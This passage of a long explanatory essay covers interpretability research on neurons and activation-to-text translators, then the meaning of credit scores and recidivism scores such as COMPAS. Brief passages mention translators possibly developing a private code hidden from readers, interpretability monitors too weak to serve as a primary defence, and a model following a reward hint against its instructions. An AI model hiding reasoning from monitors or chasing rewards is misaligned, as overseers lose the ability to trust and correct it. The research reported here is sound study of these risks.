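Later tests have given mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's vectors into another's without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that widely used measures of similarity tend to rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, although the models still overlapped somewhat in which items they placed close together.

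Networks can also converge on something that people don't share. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that the same odd combinations of meanings recur in language models with different designs and training methods. If ten banks each trained a network on the same assessors' scores, all ten networks might learn the prejudice against Lucie's street. Their agreement would be evidence that the prejudice was in the data, but not that it had anything to do with creditworthiness.

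### The return to single neurons

By 2026, several groups were studying neurons directly again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's workings can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

Cammarata's essay from October made the boldest case. Its main estimate for language models is for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles seem to have one main job and another 7% two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix meanings started with one idea and added others that developed from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

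It is debatable whether such a neuron has one meaning. The word "mouse" was extended to a computer device because it looked like the animal, but the word now expresses two concepts. Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The essay's most famous example is also less clear-cut since Cammarata revised it on 30 October. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the revision clarifies that the neuron once thought to mix cats and cars does detect both, and that they share a V shape.

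*I Can See Everything* points out that the 1.7% of neurons Cammarata could interpret in 2023 is not directly comparable with the later, higher figure either, because it came from an older model and a different test. Other critics object to the conclusions people drew. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

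Both sides could be right, because a neuron can be easy to describe while the network is hard to understand. In the technical companion to the essay, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among most of the neurons in another Qwen model. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so at any moment its predictions depend mainly on a small share of these neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models and allowed the same rise in error. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons for each piece of text, and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has far more neurons in total, so it still used about twenty times as many. Explaining one of its predictions would therefore mean accounting for more neurons, even if each had a clear meaning.

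Researchers can also ask what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts.

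### Names are interpretations

Another program wrote a description of the "John" neuron from the text that activates it, but the description does not mention John. A researcher who relied on it would have missed the most useful fact about the neuron. The same risk arises with every method that labels its findings in human words.

A discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a unit that tracks entropy, which is roughly how disordered a physical system is. An observer without that concept would see the unit become more active when the system warms up and when two gases mix, and might conclude that it responds to several unrelated things rather than to a single property. If SmartCredit had a neuron for gloobishness, the bank might likewise dismiss it as noise or name it after the nearest human concept.

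Researchers can test a feature's name by checking whether it predicts what the feature does in new cases, and early names did badly on this test. Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence ratings had high error rates, and they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions implied. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another.

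Recent descriptions of neurons are much better. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and then describe them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with a simulation based on the descriptions. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Their system could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

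These results are impressive, but random text is an easy comparison. This comparison can show that a neuron is related to Colorado without showing whether the neuron represents Colorado or the Rocky Mountains. A bank needs to distinguish concepts at least as close as these.

Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 90 have both late payments and an overdraft, 10 have only late payments, 10 have only an overdraft, and 890 have neither. A neuron in SmartCredit fires for everyone with an overdraft and lowers their scores, but the bank calls it the "late payments" neuron. The name is wrong, but it correctly predicts whether the neuron fires for 980 of the 1,000 applicants. An applicant with both problems might take the bank's advice and pay every bill on time for a year, and the neuron would still lower their score because of the overdraft. The bank could have discovered its mistake by checking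 the 20 applicants who had only one of the two problems.

More detailed names for neurons may help. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that breaks an explanation of a neuron into separate conditions that researchers can test, then groups similar conditions. It can give one neuron several meanings, such as one related to expressing causes and another to handling prepositions. The number of meanings still depends partly on how the system groups the conditions.

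Descriptions of neurons can be useful even when they are incomplete. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Translating activity into text

A short name leaves out a lot, so some researchers now translate activations into paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model for this. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list close to the original.

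The training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activations, not directly for being true, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Rebuilding worked nearly as well after they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

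The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model wrote. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

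A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not mention the new answer. The researchers asked for an odd number but included a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the description, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, as expected if the description had captured how the model represented the reward.

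The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Researchers can catch errors about the text by reading it, but they cannot check claims about a model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends confirming such claims by other methods. Translating activations also takes a lot of computation, because the system writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every list of activations.

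Translation has another limit if a model has alien concepts. The descriptions began as imitations of ordinary summaries, and training kept them readable, so they could only approximate an alien concept in familiar words. The concept might also be part of the 20% to 40% of the variation that the descriptions missed, though much of that could be unimportant detail.

Despite these problems, translation has become more attractive as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities during 2026. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

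This kind of translator starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it would not work for SmartCredit, which cannot write. The bank would have to use probes and interventions instead. It could look for a direction inside SmartCredit that separates people on Lucie's street from similar people elsewhere, remove it, and run her application again. If her score rose from 550 to 640 while other applicants' scores stayed much the same, the bank would have good evidence that her street had counted against her, and would know what to investigate before refusing her again.

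## Do credit-scoring systems track creditworthiness?

If the bank finds that Lucie's street lowers her score, it still has to decide what a correct score would have been. That depends on what creditworthiness is, and people in lending use the word for several different properties.

### Four meanings of creditworthiness

German data protection law refers to a person's "ability and willingness to pay", a phrase quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A person can have one without the other, since a rich person may ignore bills and someone willing to pay may lose the income to do so.

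Default is an event that lenders have to define. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. Default is also different from the lender's profit. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a sound scoring system evaluates creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, which include limiting bad debts and operating costs.

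| Borrower | Willing to pay | Able to pay | Falls 90 days behind | Lender profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a job and has no savings | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is wealthy but ignores the debt | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goes abroad for four months, then pays the arrears and late fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repays so early that the interest does not cover costs | Yes | Yes | No | No |

SmartCredit learned from human assessors' opinions, but developers usually train real scoring systems on repayment records. These records are clearly better training data, because an assessor's dislike of a street does not directly alter the record of who paid. If labels determine which property an output represents, that property here is something like "will fall 90 days behind within two years". The first three borrowers in the table all get the same label, although only one was unable to pay and only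 one was unwilling.

Because of the two-year limit, a borrower who stops paying a 25-year mortgage in the third year counts as a success in the training data. FICO scores also rank people instead of giving each a fixed probability of default, so the default rate among people with a given score can rise in a recession even if the ranking stays accurate.

Within these limits, credit scores predict credit risk. The US Federal Reserve reported to Congress in 2007 that they did so for the population as a whole and for every major demographic group.

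### Character and desert

The word "credit" comes from the Latin for "believe" or "trust", and lenders used to judge character openly. The banker J. P. Morgan told a congressional committee in 1912 that character came before money or property, and that a man he did not trust could not borrow from him, whatever collateral he offered. Calling someone creditworthy in this sense is partly praise, like calling them trustworthy.

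Default does not measure a borrower's honesty or care. Suppose a factory announces that it will close, and the probability that one of its workers will default jumps from 3% to 20% overnight. The worker is now a worse risk but is as honest and careful as before. Someone planning a fraud, meanwhile, might repay small loans on time for two years to qualify for a large one.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, assigns people to groups with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. This is a sensible way to estimate a probability, but it holds each applicant responsible for what strangers did, which makes it a poor way to judge what a person deserves. German law seems to partly reflect this concern. According to the text quoted by the CJEU, a lender may not use a score calculated only from address data, and people must be told before their address is used in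 a calculation at all. SmartCredit would meet the first requirement because Lucie's street is only one of its 100,000 inputs.

A credit score therefore doesn't track creditworthiness in the moral sense, which is unsurprising because its labels don't record blame. A bank that only wants to know who will repay doesn't need it to. But people may misread a score as a moral judgment, and this is more likely outside lending. In the United States, employers, landlords and insurers also use credit reports, and an employer may well take a poor credit history as a sign that someone is careless or dishonest.

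### Lenders see only the loans they made

Even a lender who only wants to predict default has incomplete data. Applicants who were refused a loan had no chance to repay or default, so the data has no outcome, or "label", for them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

An invented example shows how a bank's lending records can mislead a credit-scoring program. Loan officers interviewed 1,000 applicants. They approved most employees but approved freelancers only if something in the interview reassured them, such as a long contract with a reliable client. Nobody recorded these details.

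| | Applied | Accepted | Accepted and defaulted | Refused but would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 600 | 60 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Freelancers | 200 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

A program trained on the accepted loans will predict that freelancers and employees default equally often, but 25% of all freelance applicants would default, compared with about 11% of employees. If the bank stopped interviewing applicants and accepted everyone on the program's advice, it would expect 100 defaults and get 140. Testing the program on old loans left out of its training would not reveal the problem, because the officers chose those loans too.

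The gap can also hide good borrowers. If the officers had refused everyone from Lucie's street, the bank would have no repayment records from there, and the program would have no data showing that the officers were wrong.

Lenders cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, so they estimate it, a practice called "reject inference". For example, they may check whether a refused applicant got a similar loan elsewhere and repaid it. But these applicants may differ from others who were refused, because another lender accepted them, perhaps for reasons that do not appear in the file. More convincing evidence would come from lending to a small random sample of the people the program would refuse, but the bank would lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers would end up with debts they could not repay.

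### Thin files

Some people have little credit history because they are young, have recently arrived in the country or have mostly paid in cash. Lenders call their records thin files.

The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) measured how accurately credit scores predict default, using American credit records linked to data on income and ethnicity. They found that scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for people in the poorest fifth of the population than for those with higher incomes. Most of the difference came from borrowers' credit files, not from the scoring formula. Fitting a separate formula to minority borrowers did little to help, because it could not supply information that the files lacked. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the disparity in mortgage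 approval rates.

Less precise scores can harm a group even if they are right about it on average. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 2% chance of defaulting and half have an 18% chance, and a bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk is below 8%. One group has full credit files, so the bank can tell the two halves apart and lends to the safer one. The other group has files too thin to separate the halves, so the bank gives everyone the group's average risk of 10% and refuses them all, including the safer half, who are just as likely to repay as the people who got loans.

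The bank's 10% estimate is correct in that 10% of the people who receive it would default. But it reflects the limits of the bank's information as much as any one person's risk. If the bank told everyone it refused "you are a poor risk", it would be wrong about half of them, but it could accurately tell them all "we could not tell whether you are a good risk". If the bank instead lent to anyone with an estimate below 12%, the thin files would help the risky borrowers, who would get loans that similar people with full files would be refused.

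### The price of a loan can cause default

A credit score can affect the repayment it is meant to predict. A low score often means a higher interest rate, which makes the monthly payments harder to meet. Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen (2017) studied American adjustable-rate mortgages whose rates fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. They estimated that halving a borrower's monthly payment cut the delinquency rate by more than half.

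Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction, because making the prediction helps to change what it is about. Suppose that 5% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate:

actual default rate = 5% + ½ × predicted default rate

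If the bank predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, 7% do. It retrains the program and predicts 7%, and 8.5% default. When it predicts 8.5%, 9.25% default. The predictions keep rising towards 10%, where they stop because a prediction of 10% leads to a default rate of 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor stable when it is still the best one for the data its use produces. They also showed that retraining settles in this way only if people do not react too strongly to the predictions. If each percentage point of predicted risk added more than a point to the default rate here, the predictions would keep climbing.

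Once the bank's default rate reaches 10%, the program will look accurate in its records, but half of the defaults it predicts would not have happened at the lowest interest rate. These borrowers' risk of default is 5% or 10% depending on the terms of the loan. People usually talk about creditworthiness as if it belonged to the person alone, but default risk depends on both the borrower and the loan.

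### Machine learning and language models in lending

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. Lenders now also use machine learning systems that can detect combinations of factors. Upstart, an American lending platform, makes about nine in ten of its loans without human involvement. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of the British financial firms that responded used some form of AI, and 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

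Large language models mostly do the work around a lending decision, such as reading payslips, summarising applications and drafting letters. Using one to make the decision introduces another difficulty, because a scorecard is built from repayment records, while a language model is trained largely on what people have written, where the word "creditworthy" has associations that go well beyond repayment. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave language models real American mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved equally often. Telling the models to avoid bias nearly closed that gap. Much newer models have replaced these, so the figures may not apply today, but the experiment shows that a system can use lenders' vocabulary fluently while responding to something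 irrelevant to repayment.

### Reasons under American law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or cutting a credit limit, must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the main federal regulator of consumer finance. Its official commentary on this requirement in Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

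The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. It must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a main reason for refusal, even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

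For a scorecard, the commentary allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. With invented points for Lucie, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | Lucie | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
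|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 100 | 130 | 165 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Income | 70 | 90 | 95 |

Lucie's largest shortfall is 40 points on length of residence when she is compared with people who just passed, but 65 points on payment history when she is compared with everyone. The law accepts either as the first reason on her notice. So even for a program that only adds up points, the main reason depends on which group she is compared with.

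A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce the law, takes the view that a lender still may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. Many lenders use a second program to estimate which inputs affected the first one's output. The bureau pointed out that such explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

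The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders who tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, the bureau thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because it affected income. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if the actual reason was shopping at a particular type of store. By the same reasoning, a bank that marked Lucie down for following French film fans could not give only "online activity" as the reason.

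The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would now issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so would reduce the burden on companies, but it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The circulars were never themselves binding. Regulation B and its commentary still require accurate and specific reasons, so a lender that cannot explain its network would still seem to be breaking the rules. The bureau is now less likely to take action against such a lender, although state authorities and other federal regulators can also enforce the law.

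The bureau has since weakened another protection. In April 2026 it amended Regulation B to remove "disparate impact", the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The other main changes, which concern discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, do not affect the notices. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that civil rights and community groups have challenged them in two lawsuits, one filed in October. The parties in the earlier case will submit arguments until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*.

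If most people on Lucie's street belonged to one ethnic group, marking down applicants who lived there would hurt that group more than others. Lucie could no longer use Regulation B to object on that ground alone. An accurate notice would therefore matter more to her, since it might be her only evidence of why the bank refused her.

### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It also gives people the right to "meaningful information" about such decisions.

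In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. This left her with nobody to ask, because the lender usually does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

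Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to have a human intervene and contest the result.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what a person assessed by an automated system should be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as inadequate. The assessment company later gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation.

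The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

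### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

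Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Whoever uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this right can apply even when an employee makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

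Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements and the Act's general starting date did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes. But the article covers only decisions that use high-risk systems, and a bank might argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Until a court or regulator settles this, the GDPR gives refused borrowers a firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

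### Does a legal reason need a shared concept?

Neither American nor European law requires a scoring system to have the concept of creditworthiness. In the United States, a true statement of which inputs mattered most is enough. The European standard is higher, because the explanation must help the person contest the decision, but facts about inputs may satisfy it too. It might be enough to tell Lucie that she would have got the loan if she had not followed the French film fans. This gives her a cause of the refusal but not necessarily a reason for it, because she could unfollow them all and get a better score without becoming any more likely to repay.

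The inputs do need names that people understand. "Age of automobile" is informative because Lucie knows what it means. If SmartCredit had refused her for being gloobish, "gloobish" would be accurate but useless to her, and "unstable income" would be the kind of approximate reason that the 2023 circular rejected. The bank could instead cite the ordinary data that SmartCredit used to calculate gloobishness. But if thousands of inputs each contributed a little, any list of four would leave out most of the explanation. A lender that takes the duty to give reasons seriously therefore has to avoid some alien concepts, even if they predict default well.

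Contesting a decision can require knowing more than its inputs. Lucie can correct a wrong address without knowing what her score means. But if all her data are right and she still thinks the verdict is wrong, she and the bank have to agree on what the verdict means. The Austrian customer could use her bank statements to rebut a claim that she couldn't pay €10 a month, but they would be much weaker evidence against a claim that people with similar data often fall behind.

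The bank can make the claim specific by stating what the score predicts, for example that 12% of applicants with a score like Lucie's fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. The bank can say this and be held to it even if SmartCredit has no concepts. Lucie could then ask how many of those applicants had little credit history, what interest rate they paid and whether the bank had ever lent to anyone from her street.

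## Do sentencing tools track the risk of reoffending?

Courts, prisons and probation services also use scores to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. A wrong score can do more damage here than in lending, because a judge who believes it may send someone to prison. The best-known ruling on using such scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), about a score called COMPAS.

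### The Loomis case

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them when sentencing him.

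The judge received a report on Loomis with his COMPAS scores attached. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, and Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

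In a dialogue by Cappelen and Dever, a philosopher says that Loomis "was found guilty of participating in a drive-by shooting" and got six years partly because of a machine learning program. The sentence length is correct, but no court convicted him of the shooting. The judge did find the prosecution's account of the shooting more believable than Loomis's, and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor.

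The score's effect on the sentence is harder to determine. The judge cited it at sentencing but said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". That may be true, but people do not always know what influenced their decisions.

### What the court allowed

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. He couldn't check its accuracy, because the company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score relied on data about groups, when he had a right to a sentence based on his own case, and that it took account of his sex. The court rejected these arguments but limited what judges may do with a score.

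Judges may use the tool to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision is safe. They must also explain what else supports the sentence.

These rules are hard to follow together. A judge who concludes, partly from the score, that an offender would be unsafe in the community will usually choose prison, so the score has influenced the decision to imprison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked and had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief explaining it.

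The court required any report containing the scores to warn judges that:

- the company keeps secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
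- the developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about groups concerns what the score means. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offence on record. A judge who takes "high risk of violence" to mean "violent person" has therefore misread the score. The score is still evidence about the individual, and the warning goes too far if it implies otherwise. A smoker's risk of lung cancer is also estimated from data about other smokers, and it still gives that smoker a reason to worry.

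### A questionnaire with a formula

*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes COMPAS as an actuarial tool, meaning it estimates risk from statistics about groups, as an insurer does. It uses answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Outsiders have tried to work out the formula from published scores. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) reports that the data did not fully agree with the company's documentation, and offers a conjecture about how the score depends on age.

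It makes sense to ask whether a COMPAS score of 9 is about reoffending or about something that usually accompanies it, even though no one would say that a questionnaire understands crime. The theories under which SmartCredit's score might mean something don't require a neural network. They base a score's meaning on the data behind it, its designers' purposes and the way people use it, and COMPAS has all of these.

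In Cappelen and Dever's dialogue, a sceptical engineer called Alfred replies that the judge, not COMPAS, said Loomis was high risk. This is quite plausible for a questionnaire, but the problem remains because the judge had no independent way of measuring risk on a scale of 1 to 10. If the score tracks something other than reoffending, a judge who relies on it to say "likely to reoffend" is still making a claim about reoffending, but the evidence for that claim is weaker than it looks.

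### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

No official record lists every crime a person commits after release, so researchers count new arrests or convictions as proxies for reoffending. Northpointe's guide describes the COMPAS score as predicting "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years, but when the company tested the score in 2009, it counted arrests that led to charges.

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending because police sometimes arrest innocent people and often fail to arrest guilty ones. This would matter less if every offender had the same chance of arrest. The tools' scores would then understate everyone's risk of reoffending to a similar degree but still rank people in roughly the right order.

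For drug and traffic offences, there is ample evidence that members of racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest, because police go looking for these crimes in some places more than others. Many researchers have therefore preferred to test risk scores on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined whether those arrests are a better guide. They used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. The share that led to an arrest was:

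| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested, which is the opposite of the pattern for drug crime. Much of the difference came from where the offences happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city the rates for black and white offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, and that people in heavily policed areas may be less willing to help the police. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. The data also exclude unreported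 crimes, and victims report only about two in five violent crimes.

The effect on a risk score could be large. Suppose two people, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault that comes to police attention in the next two years. At the arrest rates above, the person in Nashville has about a 22% chance of being arrested for it and the person in Memphis about a 10% chance. If a score trained on arrests could distinguish them, it would rate the person in Memphis as much safer. It would also tend to underestimate the risk posed by people likely to commit rape, because few rapes lead to an arrest. Correcting the outcome data would not be enough, because previous arrests are also inputs to the score.

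These errors are systematic, like the old assessors' prejudice against Lucie's street. If an output stands for whatever best explains its training labels, a score trained on arrest records means "will be arrested again". But the designers intended it to predict reoffending, which is a reason to say that it means "will reoffend" and is often wrong. Under either interpretation, a judge who wants to know about reoffending needs to know how the police behave where the defendant lives.

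### The ProPublica dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Its journalists had obtained scores from Broward County in Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the following counts, where "higher risk" means a medium or high score:

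| | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

COMPAS made harmful mistakes more often about black defendants and lenient ones more often about white defendants. Among people without a new arrest, it had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rate). Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rate).

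Northpointe replied that the score was equally trustworthy for black and white defendants. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. This percentage is the label's predictive value. Other researchers defended COMPAS on similar grounds, pointing out that defendants with the same score were arrested again at about the same rate whatever their race, a property called calibration.

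*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in ProPublica's data and calculates that the overall rate of new arrests was 36.2%, not 45.1%. Correcting the mistake lowers the predictive values given above but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its accusation.

### Why both sides' figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the pattern ProPublica found follows from arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who go on to have a new arrest. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the predictive value. In a group of N people:

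1. Np people have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because PPV is the share of flags that are correct. The number of wrong flags is therefore Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is this number divided by the N(1 − p) people who have no new arrest.

N cancels out, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

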